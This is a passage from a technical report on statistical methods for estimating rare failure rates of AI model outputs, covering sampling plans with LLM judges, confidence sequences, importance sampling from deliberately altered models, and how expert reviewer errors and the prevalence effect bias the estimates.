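| Largest P-value over all divisions | 0.74% | Yes |
| Stringer bound with weights | 0.81% | Not proved |
| Separate limits, added together | 1.02% | Yes |
| Largest P-value, using Fisher's rule | 1.14% | Yes |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 6.0% | Yes |

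(The Stringer figure treats the 500 reviews as independent draws from the whole pool, with the same chances of selection.)

Ottoboni and colleagues use Fisher's rule, which multiplies the separate P-values from the strata and then corrects for combining them. This suits elections in which both strata provide evidence. Here the flagged reviews provide almost no evidence about the unflagged group, so the correction raises the limit with little benefit.

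Hoeffding's inequality uses only the sample sizes, the strata's shares of the pool and the fact that every label lies between 0 and 1. It gives such a high limit because it doesn't account for how rare failures are. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing AI benchmark scores, always reports an interval of this kind alongside a normal-curve interval, because the first can be too wide to be useful and the second is reliable only for large samples. When failures are rare, it would be better to report the estimate with one of the exact methods than with either of these intervals.

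### What a Bayesian prior adds

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the verdicts. Evaluators can base the prior on what they learned from earlier models. The analysis gives the probability that the failure rate is below a chosen level, which is what most readers want to know.

When the experts find no failures, however, the answer depends heavily on the prior. If evaluators treat every failure rate from 0 to 100% in the unflagged group as equally likely, the 95% upper limit after 419 clean reviews is 0.71%, almost exactly the limit calculated earlier. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for evaluators who claim no prior knowledge, gives 0.46%. The two limits differ by about 250 failures, and the data can't determine which prior is better.

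A prior based on past evidence has a much larger effect. If the evaluators count their experience with earlier models as about 5,000 clean unflagged reviews, the limit falls to 0.055%, or about 55 unflagged failures. More than 90% of the evidence behind that limit comes from the prior.

This is reasonable if the new model fails in the same ways as the old ones. But if the judge missed 600 of the new model's failures, the experts would expect to find only two or three in 419 reviews. So few failures would barely change the prior, and the limit would be too low almost every time. Ottoboni and colleagues note that Bayesian audits are generally not risk-limiting, because their guarantee doesn't hold for every possible outcome. Evaluators who use an informative prior should therefore also report the limit without it.

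### Stopping when the numbers look good

The limits so far assume that the evaluators fixed the number of reviews in advance. In practice they may check the results as verdicts arrive and stop once they can make the claim they want.

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time and its developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less often. Reviewing 299 randomly chosen outputs is enough if the experts find no failures. If they find one, the developer extends the review to 473 outputs, which is enough if they find no more. Two failures would require 628 reviews in total, and three would require 773. Each test on its own has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the model, but with four attempts the chance of passing at least one is about 11%. A developer who could keep extending the review indefinitely would almost certainly pass eventually.

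A confidence sequence is an interval that is updated as data come in and stays valid no matter how often one checks it or when one stops. Statisticians can build one from an imaginary gambling game, which *Efficient Weighting Schemes for Auditing Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2024) explains. A gambler starts with $1, can't go into debt, and plays only games that are fair or biased against the gambler. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's fortune ever reaches $20 is at most 1/20, or 5%.

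To test whether the failure rate could be m, the gambler stakes a share s of the current fortune on each randomly chosen output being acceptable. The fortune is then multiplied by

1 + s × m/(1 − m) if the output is acceptable, or 1 − s if it is a failure

If the true rate is m, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. If the true rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. A fortune of $20 is therefore strong evidence that the true rate is below m. We play one game for every possible m, and the confidence sequence consists of the rates we have not yet ruled out.

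A gambler testing a failure rate of m starts with $1 and bets everything on each review being clean. After n clean reviews, the gambler has 1/(1 − m)ⁿ dollars. This reaches $20 when (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which is the equation behind the rule of three. So 500 clean reviews give an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate, even if the evaluators checked the results after every verdict. But the first failure bankrupts the gambler, who then can't rule out any more failure rates.

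Staking half the fortune each time is safer. The limit is 1.2% after 500 clean reviews and 1.5% if one of the 500 is a failure. Splitting the initial dollar between the two strategies gives limits of 0.7% and 1.7% in the same two cases. The evaluators must choose the strategy before they see the verdicts, so they have to decide how much higher a limit to accept in one case to get a lower one in the other.

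### Betting on uneven samples

When some outputs are more likely to be sampled than others, the gambler bets on weighted verdicts. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, warns that a sampling plan with low variance can still give a wide confidence sequence if some of its weights are large. The larger the maximum weight, the smaller the bets must be, so that the gambler doesn't go broke on the most heavily weighted failure.

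Suppose all 500 reviews are drawn from the whole pool and none finds an unflagged failure. However the gambler bets, the limit is at least about 3/500 times the largest weight, where random review gives every output a weight of 1. This minimum is 0.7% for the Neyman split, 1.2% for the even split, and nearly 30% for the plan with only 10 unflagged reviews.

Another option is to run a separate game in each stratum. Spertus and colleagues multiply the fortunes and test every possible division of the failures among the strata. With two strata, a fortune of about $4.50 in each is enough to rule out a division, because the product reaches $20. Adding separate limits would require about $39.50 in each. Evaluators who want a valid interval for every stratum must accept a wider overall interval. Hait shows that adding up the separate intervals from J similar, equally weighted strata makes the overall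 one at least √J times as wide, which is more than three times as wide for ten strata.

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, apply betting to a problem much like expert review. An AI system scores a company's transactions, but nobody knows how accurate it is on the new records. Human auditors check transactions one at a time, without repeats, until the interval for the misstated share of the money is narrow enough. After each check, the method can change the remaining transactions' chances of selection. It also subtracts the misstatements already found, so the bets cover only the transactions not yet checked.

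If the scores are known to be accurate, Shekhar and colleagues sample items in proportion to their recorded value times their score. This condition is strict because every score must be within a fixed percentage of the true misstated share. For pass-or-fail labels, the judge must therefore score every acceptable output zero and every failure above zero. A judge with 920 false alarms and 20 missed failures falls far short of this condition.

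When the accuracy of the judge's scores is unknown, the method samples outputs by recorded value alone. It uses the scores only to reduce noise, with a coefficient that shrinks towards zero if they prove uninformative. In a pool where every output counts equally, sampling by value is the same as random review. The approach is safe, but it gives up the main benefit of having a judge.

### A confidence sequence for LLM judges

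Gao and colleagues' November 2026 method favours items with uncertain labels and keeps more of that benefit. It gives every item at least a fixed minimum chance of human review, which was 5% in most of their experiments. This keeps the weights bounded, so the gambler can always place a safe bet.

The confidence sequence is valid because the method selects items at random with known probabilities. Bad judges make it wider but don't make it invalid. Gao and colleagues tested its validity in simulations where all the judges were biased in the same direction, where their errors were highly correlated, and where they all failed on the same 8% of items. The sequence kept its stated confidence level each time.

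In the Chatbot Arena result mentioned earlier, the method needed about 870 human labels, against 1,100 for the best rival, to estimate how often a DeepSeek model agreed with human preferences. It also needed the fewest labels to estimate the share of misinformation in a set of headlines, at 616 against 742.

A confidence sequence lets reviewers stop at any time, but it is wider than an interval calculated once at a sample size fixed in advance. In one set of simulations with about 2,000 labels, the confidence sequence was about 5.4 percentage points wide at the end, compared with 3.4 points for the fixed-size interval.

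None of these outcomes was rare. The DeepSeek model agreed with people about 62% of the time, and 55% of the headlines were misinformation. The running example has 100,000 outputs and a budget of 500 reviews, so a minimum review chance of 5% would require about 5,000 reviews, ten times the budget. The minimum has to be below 0.5%, which makes the largest possible weight more than ten times what it was in most of the experiments. Gao and colleagues also tested candidate rates only at intervals of 0.25 percentage points. A finer grid would be easy to add, but the existing one has no value between zero and 0.25%, which is two and a half times the failure rate in the running example.

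## Can failures be made more frequent before experts look?

The methods so far start from a fixed pool of outputs, so the rarity of failures limits even the best sampling plan with 500 reviews. Evaluators with enough access to the model can instead alter it to fail more often, label a batch of its outputs, and use those labels to calculate the normal model's failure rate. In tests on generated code, this has measured rates of about 1 in 100,000 with roughly 1,000 labels. But the estimate can be badly wrong, because the altered model may not fail in the same ways as the normal one.

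### Weighting outputs from an altered model

Importance sampling from a fixed pool gives likely failures a higher chance of review. An altered model instead gives them a higher chance of being written. The correction is again a weight:

weight = (output's probability under the normal model)/(its probability under the altered model)

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of the weights of the failures in the batch

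The altered probabilities cancel on average, as they do with a fixed pool, so the estimate is unbiased if every failure the normal model can produce has some chance of appearing in the batch.

Suppose the normal model has only two possible answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Normal probability | Altered probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.1% | 20% | 0.005 |
| Acceptable | 99.9% | 80% | 1.249 |

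In 500 outputs from the altered model, experts would find about 100 failures, each counting as 0.005 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is therefore 100 × 0.005/500, or 0.1%. Its standard error is 0.009 percentage points, compared with 0.141 for 500 outputs from the normal model, so the variance is about 1/250 as large.

This example is artificial, because anyone who had seen the one failing answer could look up its normal probability and stop there. Real failures take more forms than anyone could list. Evaluators can calculate the probability of any single text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but they can't add up the probabilities of all failing texts, so they estimate that total by sampling and labelling.

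The estimate is also now of the chance that the model's next output is a failure, instead of the share of failures in a particular pool. The two are close for large pools. A model with a 0.1% failure rate typically produces 100 failures in 100,000 outputs, give or take 10.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

In October 2026, Reichherzer and colleagues introduced a method called ALE (Amplify, Locate, Estimate). It needs two versions of a model, such as one from before safety training and one from after, and the probability each version gives to every possible next token. It uses these to define a range of altered models, controlled by a single numerical setting. The two real versions are two points on this range, and other settings make the failure much more common.

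The evaluators must first choose a setting. A batch contains too few failures if they are still rare at that setting, but if nearly every output fails, the failure rate has levelled off and no longer shows how fast it was rising. ALE finds a setting between these extremes without labels. It generates a small number of outputs at each setting, 128 in most of the tests, and measures how far their probabilities have moved from those of the earlier version. This indicates roughly where the logarithm of the failure rate still follows a straight line.

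The evaluators then label one batch of 1,024 outputs at the chosen setting. The share of failures gives the failure rate at that setting. The same failures also show how quickly the rate changes with the setting. The failure rate P is the sum of the probabilities pᵢ of all failing outputs, so

slope of log P = sum of (pᵢ/P) × (slope of log pᵢ)

Since pᵢ/P is output i's share of all failures, the right-hand side is an average over failures. The evaluators can calculate each failure's own slope from the token probabilities, and the average over the failures in the batch estimates the slope of the whole curve. They then follow a straight line back to the version they care about:

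estimated failure rate = (failure rate in the batch) × e^(−slope × distance)

Suppose 12% of the batch fails, the slope is 2, and the target is 4 units away. The estimate is 0.12 × e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 25,000. If the slope were 1.8 instead, the estimate would be 2.2 times as high. Small errors in the slope change the estimate more the further the evaluators extrapolate.

The same labelled batch also gives a reweighted estimate, using the weights described above. Reweighting doesn't assume a straight line, but it counts only failures that appear in the batch. ALE reports the extrapolated figure and uses the reweighted one as a check.

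Reichherzer and colleagues compared the extrapolated estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates in versions of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. Of these rates, 29 came from one-line code completions and 12 from whole functions. The estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. The lowest rates were around 1 in 100,000, so 500,000 random outputs would contain about five such failures.

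The direct counts are themselves uncertain. Some are based on only five failures, which gives a 95% interval from about a third of the counted rate to 2.3 times that rate. The main comparison excludes targets with fewer than five failures, so it provides little evidence about even rarer failures.

Smaller batches also worked fairly well. In a wider set of 49 one-line targets, batches of 256 labels gave 39 estimates within a factor of three, and batches of 64 gave 35. The choice of setting mattered more than batch size. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved the batch one unit towards more frequent failures, only 6 of 35 extrapolated estimates stayed within a factor of three.

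ALE gives no estimate when more than half of the batch fails. In one such case, 698 of 1,024 outputs failed, and extrapolation would have overestimated the two target rates by factors of 11 and 71. Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after seeing the direct count for that case, so it still needs testing on new cases.

### When the batch lacks a kind of failure

An altered model can fail often and still rarely produce the failures that matter most. Suppose the normal model fails 0.1% of the time, in two different ways.

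| Kind of failure | Normal probability | Altered probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02% | 20% | 0.001 |
| B | 0.08% | 0.01% | 8 |

In about 95% of batches of 500, the experts find about 100 failures of kind A and none of kind B, so the estimate is 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate. Most of the other batches contain one failure of kind B, which raises the estimate to about 1.6%, 16 times the true rate. The estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is 0.358 percentage points, two and a half times that of random review.

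Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate these two sources of error. If a share r of the altered model's outputs are failures, then

(relative standard error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where D measures how much the mix of failures differs between the two models. The first term is large when failures are scarce in the batch, and the second when some kinds are underrepresented. In the example with one kind of failure, the terms are 4 and 0. With two kinds, they are 4 and about 6,400.

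The evaluators can't rely on the batch to reveal this problem. In the typical batch above, all 100 failures have the same weight, so the calculated standard error is tiny and the effective sample size looks perfect. Yang and colleagues warn that evaluators can't tell from the observed weights whether the batch is missing some kinds of failure.

Reichherzer and colleagues saw the same problem in whole functions. They defined coverage as the share of the target's directly counted failures whose program also appeared among the altered model's failures. The table gives each estimate as a multiple of the direct count, so 1 is ideal.

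| Task and model version | Direct failure rate | Coverage | Extrapolated | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later | 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| File parsing, later | 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| File parsing, latest | 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Login tokens, later | 0.11% | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| Encryption, earlier | 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Text patterns, later | 0.019% | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |
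| Key size, earlier | 0.72% | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Reweighting was usually the more accurate method when coverage was nearly complete. At low coverage, its estimate was 77 times too low in one case and 11 times too high in another, where a rare failure happened to appear once and dominated the estimate. In a separate test on one-line completions, a single output supplied 99.1% of one reweighted estimate. A batch from a slightly different setting did not contain that output, and its estimate was 283 times too low, although the median error across all 35 targets at that setting was only a factor of 1.33.

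The 13 file-parsing programs mentioned earlier, which loaded the file safely but still failed the test, suggest why coverage can be low. The training had taught the model only to choose the safe loading method, so reversing it mainly made unsafe loading more common. Safety training may remove only the kinds of failure it targets, and reversing it won't necessarily make the remaining kinds more frequent.

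Extrapolation did much better than reweighting in the first row, but this may be partly luck. According to the reweighted estimate, the programs in that batch account for only about 1% of the target rate, so there is no obvious reason why a line based on them should lead to the correct total.

A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri (2026), *Predicting Rare LLM Failures With 30× Fewer Rollouts*, gives an example of extrapolation underestimating a failure rate. Suppose a model calls users "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and "numbskull" once in a million, and the altered versions of the model only make "numbskull" more common. Extrapolating from those versions gives an insult rate of about one in a million, roughly a tenth of the true rate.

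A large gap between the extrapolated and reweighted estimates is a warning sign, but both can be inaccurate even when the gap is small. In the third row of the table, they differ by a factor of about 3, less than in the fifth row, yet both are far too low. Coverage can't be used to check the estimates in practice, because measuring it requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace.

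Drawing some of the outputs from the normal model limits the damage, as in a defensive mixture. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this when sampling failure-prone test inputs. If half of the outputs in the two-kind example came from the normal model, no weight could exceed 2, and the standard error would fall from 0.358 to 0.169 points. In the one-kind example, the same mixture would raise the standard error only from 0.009 to 0.013 points.

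Even with this protection, an altered model doesn't help to prove that failures are rare. Some kind of failure might appear only in the normal model's outputs, so only those outputs can rule it out. If 250 of them contain no such failure, the upper limit on its rate is still 1.2%, twice the limit from 500 clean outputs.

### Other ways to reach rare failures

Angell and colleagues use reweighting alone. They steer the model's internal activity towards the behaviour they want to measure, use a labelled pilot to choose the best altered version, and reweight its outputs. Their method matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The direct estimates used 10,000 samples each, which would contain only about one failure at that rate, so the evidence is stronger for more common failures.

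They also mix the altered model with the normal one at every token. This ensures that the altered model can write anything the normal one can, but it doesn't keep the weights small. With an equal mixture, the weight can double at each token, so it has no useful limit over a long output.

Pernice and Aranguri use extrapolation alone. They measure failure rates at several points between a model and a less safe variant, fit a straight line to the logarithms of those rates, and extend it to the original model. They tested how well this separated prompts that drew at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts from prompts that drew none. On Qwen 3 4B, it matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer outputs, but a method could separate prompts well and still be wrong about their failure rates. Extrapolation also beat a simple form of importance sampling that drew every output from the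 less safe variant, without the refinements that Angell and colleagues use.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with versions of both methods. With the same number of labels, fitting a line to four settings was off by a median factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE. Choosing the setting with a labelled pilot, as Angell and colleagues do, and then reweighting was the most accurate on one-line completions, with a median factor of 1.19. But it needed about four times as many labels, and its estimates were far off on functions with low coverage. The comparison used ALE's range of altered models, so it doesn't show how well the full steering method would have done.

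Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, down to one in a billion, on two small models. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in the output, so the researchers could calculate the true probabilities precisely. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the truth, using 128 outputs after training the altered model. The method was less effective when an event could happen in more ways. It reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of up to 2,090 when three words had to appear in a fixed order, but only up to 196 when they could appear in any order.

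Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, searched for rare outputs by repeatedly rewriting the ends of texts and favouring changes that brought them closer to the target event. They estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their own events with a similar amount of computing, it found none of the events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

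Another approach samples only from the unaltered model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model at intervals while it writes. They group similar partial outputs, make extra copies in groups that look likely to lead to failures, and drop some outputs from the others. This leaves each group's total weight unchanged, so the estimate is unbiased even if the groups are poorly chosen.

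This helps when the definition of failure changes after sampling. In one test on toxic stories, Liu, Didier and colleagues broadened the definition, which raised the true rate from about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 3,500. Two methods that sample from an altered model then gave estimates about 60% too low, because their outputs had been drawn for the original definition. The researchers' own method was off by at most 14%. Expert reviewers could face the same problem if they discover a new kind of harm during the review and add it to their guidance.

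The method is still imprecise for very rare failures. On a prompt with a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000, estimates from runs of 14,336 outputs each varied by more than the rate itself. The best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

### Rare failures across many prompts

All of these methods estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt. Two earlier papers studied how failures vary between prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often random inputs make a small model rank a particular token as the most likely next one. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Importance sampling over inputs worked best. They also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating into its tail, which was less accurate but doesn't require finding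 an input that triggers the event. That is an advantage for the rarest events, since *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no such input and estimates a probability of zero.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead use the highest-risk prompts in a small evaluation set to forecast the worst risks across many more prompts. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that these forecasts are usually too high, which is the safer error. But they can be too low if the evaluation set has no examples of a rare type of prompt on which the model often fails. This is the same coverage problem, but for types of prompt rather than types of failure.

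Differences between prompts matter for expert review because a pool usually contains answers to many prompts. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a harmful request could change the estimated failure rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. In principle, evaluators could draw prompts at random from normal use and apply the same weights to the altered model's answers. ALE's formulas allow this, but Reichherzer and colleagues tested it only on fixed prompts.

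### Using the method with human experts

In the ALE tests, a parser checked the one-line completions and automatic tests checked the functions. No human expert labelled the outputs, so it is unknown how well ALE would work with expert labels. Angell and colleagues used language models as judges, as did Pernice and Aranguri.

At half an hour per review and $72 an hour, 1,024 expert reviews would cost about $37,000, and a batch of 256 about $9,200. That is expensive but possible for an important failure, while a separate batch for each of many prompts would quickly become too expensive. The unlabelled scan would add little to the cost because it needs no experts.

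Experts might also find the altered model's outputs harder to judge, especially if the changes make the text less coherent. In biosecurity, a batch designed to have many failures would contain many dangerous answers, and evaluators would have to keep them secure.

Using ALE also requires access to token probabilities from both versions of a model. Developers have these for their own models, and anyone can calculate them when the weights of both versions are public. Outside evaluators who can only send prompts and read answers can't use ALE unless the developer gives them the probabilities or runs the calculations for them.

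## What happens to the estimate when reviewers make mistakes?

So far, this report has assumed that every expert label is correct. Real experts sometimes call an acceptable output a failure, which is a false alarm, or call a failure acceptable, which is a miss. When failures are rare, a false alarm rate of only 0.1% can double the estimated failure rate. Experts also tend to miss a larger share of failures when they see few of them, so the choice of outputs to review can change how often they make mistakes.

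### One mistake can count as hundreds of failures

Under the Neyman allocation of 81 flagged and 419 unflagged reviews, each reviewed flagged output represents about 12 outputs, and each reviewed unflagged one represents about 236. If an expert wrongly calls one unflagged output a failure, the estimate rises by about 236 failures, more than twice the true total of 100. In the plan with only 10 unflagged reviews, the same mistake would add 9,900.

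Suppose the experts wrongly mark 0.1% of the acceptable unflagged outputs as failures. If they read all 98,980 of these outputs, they would raise about 99 false alarms. The weighted sample adds the same number to the estimated failure count on average, so the estimated failure rate rises by 0.099 percentage points, from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

In about 60% of samples, the experts still report no unflagged failures. In the rest, on average five out of six of the unflagged failures they report are mistakes. The standard error more than doubles, from 0.075 to 0.170 points.

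For the general formula, let aₕ be the share of acceptable outputs in stratum h that experts call failures, and mₕ the share of failures that they miss. The stratum has Nₕ outputs and Fₕ failures, so the estimate for it averages aₕ(Nₕ − Fₕ) + (1 − mₕ)Fₕ. Subtracting the true number Fₕ and adding up the strata gives

bias = sum over strata of [aₕ(Nₕ − Fₕ) − mₕFₕ]

This formula doesn't include the number of reviews, so the average error is the same under every sampling plan, including random review, unless the plan changes how often experts make mistakes. The table applies the formula to the running example.

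| Reviewer error | Flagged group | Unflagged group | Change in estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% false alarms | +1 | +99 | +100 |
| 30% misses | −24 | −6 | −30 |

Even if the experts missed every unflagged failure, the estimate would fall by only 20, and a false alarm rate of 0.02% would cancel that out. Confirming that the experts have a false alarm rate below that would be hard, because by the rule of three it would take about 15,000 reviews of outputs known to be acceptable, without a single false alarm.

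Missed failures affect the upper limit more. If experts find no failures in 419 unflagged outputs but miss 30% of the failures they review, the 95% upper limit for the unflagged group rises from 0.71% to about 1.01% (0.71%/0.7), or about 1,000 outputs.

### The prevalence effect

A reviewer calls an output a failure when the evidence passes a threshold. When failures are rare, people tend to raise the threshold, so they give fewer false alarms but miss more real failures. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of items that are positive. They have studied it mainly in people searching images for targets such as tumours, weapons or letters.

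Researchers separate a person's ability from their threshold. Let H be the share of positives that a person reports and A the share of negatives that they wrongly report. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(A)

criterion = −(z(H) + z(A))/2

Sensitivity measures how well the person tells positives from negatives. The criterion measures how reluctant they are to report a positive.

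*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When prevalence fell from around 50% to between 1% and 30%, people became much more reluctant to report a positive, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller than the reported average, because the largest effects came from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Few of the studies tested prevalence below 1%, so the size of the effect at 0.02% is largely unknown.

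### When a majority vote makes things worse

Asking several people to label each item does not necessarily solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which university students looked for blasts, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. When 10% of the images showed blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and majority votes of seven students missed even more.

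If each student detects a blast with probability p, and their errors are independent, a majority of three detects it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If reviewers err independently, a majority vote detects fewer blasts than a single reviewer does whenever p, the chance that a reviewer detects a blast, is below one half. With p at 48.9%, a majority of seven would miss about 52.4% of the blasts. In most of the other conditions, where individuals were usually right, voting reduced both kinds of error.

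Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a crowdsourcing platform for medical data. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images in every condition. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on those. Blasts made up either 20% or 50% of these feedback images, depending on the condition. Participants gave either yes-or-no answers or probabilities, which made four groups of about 70 people.

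The table shows the results when 20% of the feedback images were blasts.

| Source of the label | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, either type of answer | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person's probability, recalibrated | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine people's yes-or-no answers | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people's probabilities, recalibrated as a group | about 9% | about 3% |

Recalibration uses the images with known answers to adjust the stated probabilities:

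new log-odds = α × (old log-odds) + β

where α and β are the values that best fit the known answers. Adjusting each person's answers separately made the misses worse. Adjusting the average of nine people's answers as well corrected a bias that they shared. In one example, about three-quarters of the images that the group had rated between 29% and 43% likely to show a blast did show one.

When half of the feedback images were blasts, people missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, whichever type of answer they gave. The same was true of the group labels.

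The participants were students and crowd workers judging images of cells, and at least 10% of the images were positive. Experts who review AI outputs have more training and can often test a suspicion, for example by running the code. They also see far fewer failures.

### Does the effect carry over to experts?

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine screening of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

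False positives rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the formulas above, the radiologists were more reluctant to report cancer in the clinic (a criterion of 0.16 against −0.28) and less able to detect it (a sensitivity of 1.37 against 1.79). Prevalence may not explain all of this, because the settings differed. But Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists who believed they were assessing real patients should, if anything, have been more careful.

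They also cite evidence of the effect among cytologists, who screen cells for cervical cancer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that trained baggage screeners show it too.

In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) compared 25 novices with 21 professionals, most of them medical technologists. When prevalence fell from 50% to 20% and participants received feedback after every image, both groups became more reluctant to report a blast, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. But some professionals were already reluctant at the start, perhaps because blasts are rare in their ordinary work.

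Other studies of professionals found no effect of prevalence. According to Evans and colleagues, a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not change radiologists' overall accuracy, measured across all possible thresholds. That measure can stay the same when radiologists shift their threshold, and when Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, they found changes in the radiologists' confidence consistent with a shift in threshold.

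Reed, Ryan and colleagues, in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, tested the effect of expectations instead. They gave three groups, totaling 22 experienced radiologists, the same 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. Health Imaging's trade report *Radiology* quotes them as finding no evidence that expectations affected the radiologists' interpretation. The test was small and did not vary the actual share of abnormal images.

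*Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), a later study with a different result, tested 33 board-certified radiologists on 47 chest X-rays and found that they reported too many abnormalities when they expected more of them.

Experts therefore probably raise their thresholds when failures are rare, though perhaps by less than novices. All of this evidence comes from images, so the 30% miss rate from mammography may not hold for code or laboratory protocols.

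### How the sampling plan affects reviewers

Oversampling suspicious outputs makes reviewers see failures more often. In the running example, failures make up 0.1% of a random sample, 1.3% of a Neyman sample and 4% of an even split. The higher rates should reduce misses somewhat, although 1.3% is still low compared with the rates in most of the experiments.

Sending flagged and unflagged outputs to experts in separate batches creates a bigger problem, because almost all the failures they see will be in the flagged batch. Experts who know or guess which batch they have may judge flagged outputs more harshly and unflagged ones more leniently. If they wrongly reject an extra 5% of the acceptable flagged outputs, the estimate rises by 46 failures.

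Separate batches can also make the judge look more accurate than it is, because the experts' mistakes tend to match its flags. The evaluators might then underestimate how many failures the judge misses and assign too few reviews to unflagged outputs next time.

The order of the batches matters too. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, participants who had just seen a batch with few blasts, and received feedback on it, remained reluctant to call an image a blast throughout the next 120 images, although half of these were blasts.

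The simplest remedy is to shuffle all 500 outputs into one queue and hide the judge's scores. This requires no extra reviews and should make the error rates in the two groups more alike, though they may still differ because flagged outputs often look more suspicious. Evaluators should also avoid confirming each verdict during the review, since Caruso and colleagues found a larger prevalence effect when people received feedback after every item.

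### Planting known failures

Evaluators can also add known failures to the outputs that reviewers check. Airports similarly project fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners learn immediately when they have spotted a fake, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this with students looking for a T among Ls. Each student searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Mixing in 50 extra displays that each contained a T and came with feedback improved detection in the original 250, and false alarms stayed rare.

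The benefit did not extend to targets that were never planted. When students searched for both Ts and Os but only Ts were planted, they became no better at finding Os. Planting security flaws of one familiar kind might therefore do little to help an engineer notice another kind.

Planting can also increase false alarms. Chen and Howe compared it with having two people read every image, at the same total workload. In their second experiment, with targets made to look like tumours, planting raised both the share of targets found and the share of false alarms. The evidence that people became better at telling targets from other images was unconvincing, so they did not recommend a clinical trial. However, they cite studies of cytologists and baggage screeners in which short periods of frequent targets improved discrimination and also lowered the threshold for reporting a target.

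In the running example, reducing the experts' miss rate from 40% to 10% would recover 30 failures on average. A rise of only 0.03 percentage points in the false alarm rate among unflagged outputs would cancel that gain, so planting works best when a second review removes false alarms.

Planting failures also makes it possible to measure how often experts miss them. If 50 of the 500 reviews go to planted failures, about 11% of the outputs the experts read will be failures. If they miss 30% of the planted ones, the standard error of that miss rate is about 6.5 percentage points. The standard error of the failure rate rises only from 0.075 to 0.079 percentage points, because 450 reviews remain for the real sample. The planted outputs must be excluded from the failure-rate estimate, and the measured miss rate applies only to failures about as hard to spot as the planted ones.

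### Asking for probabilities

Experts could give the probability that each output is a failure instead of a yes-or-no verdict, but averaging these probabilities would be risky. If experts cautiously gave every acceptable unflagged output a 1% chance of being a failure, the estimate would rise by about 990 failures, ten times the true number.

Recalibration could reduce this error, but it would have to be accurate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. The best result in the field experiment also used nine people per image. With nine experts per output, a budget of 500 reviews would cover only 55 outputs.

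Probabilities are more useful for deciding what to check again. An expert who would have answered "acceptable" might give an output a 30% chance of being a failure, and a second expert could then look at it.

### What second reviews cost

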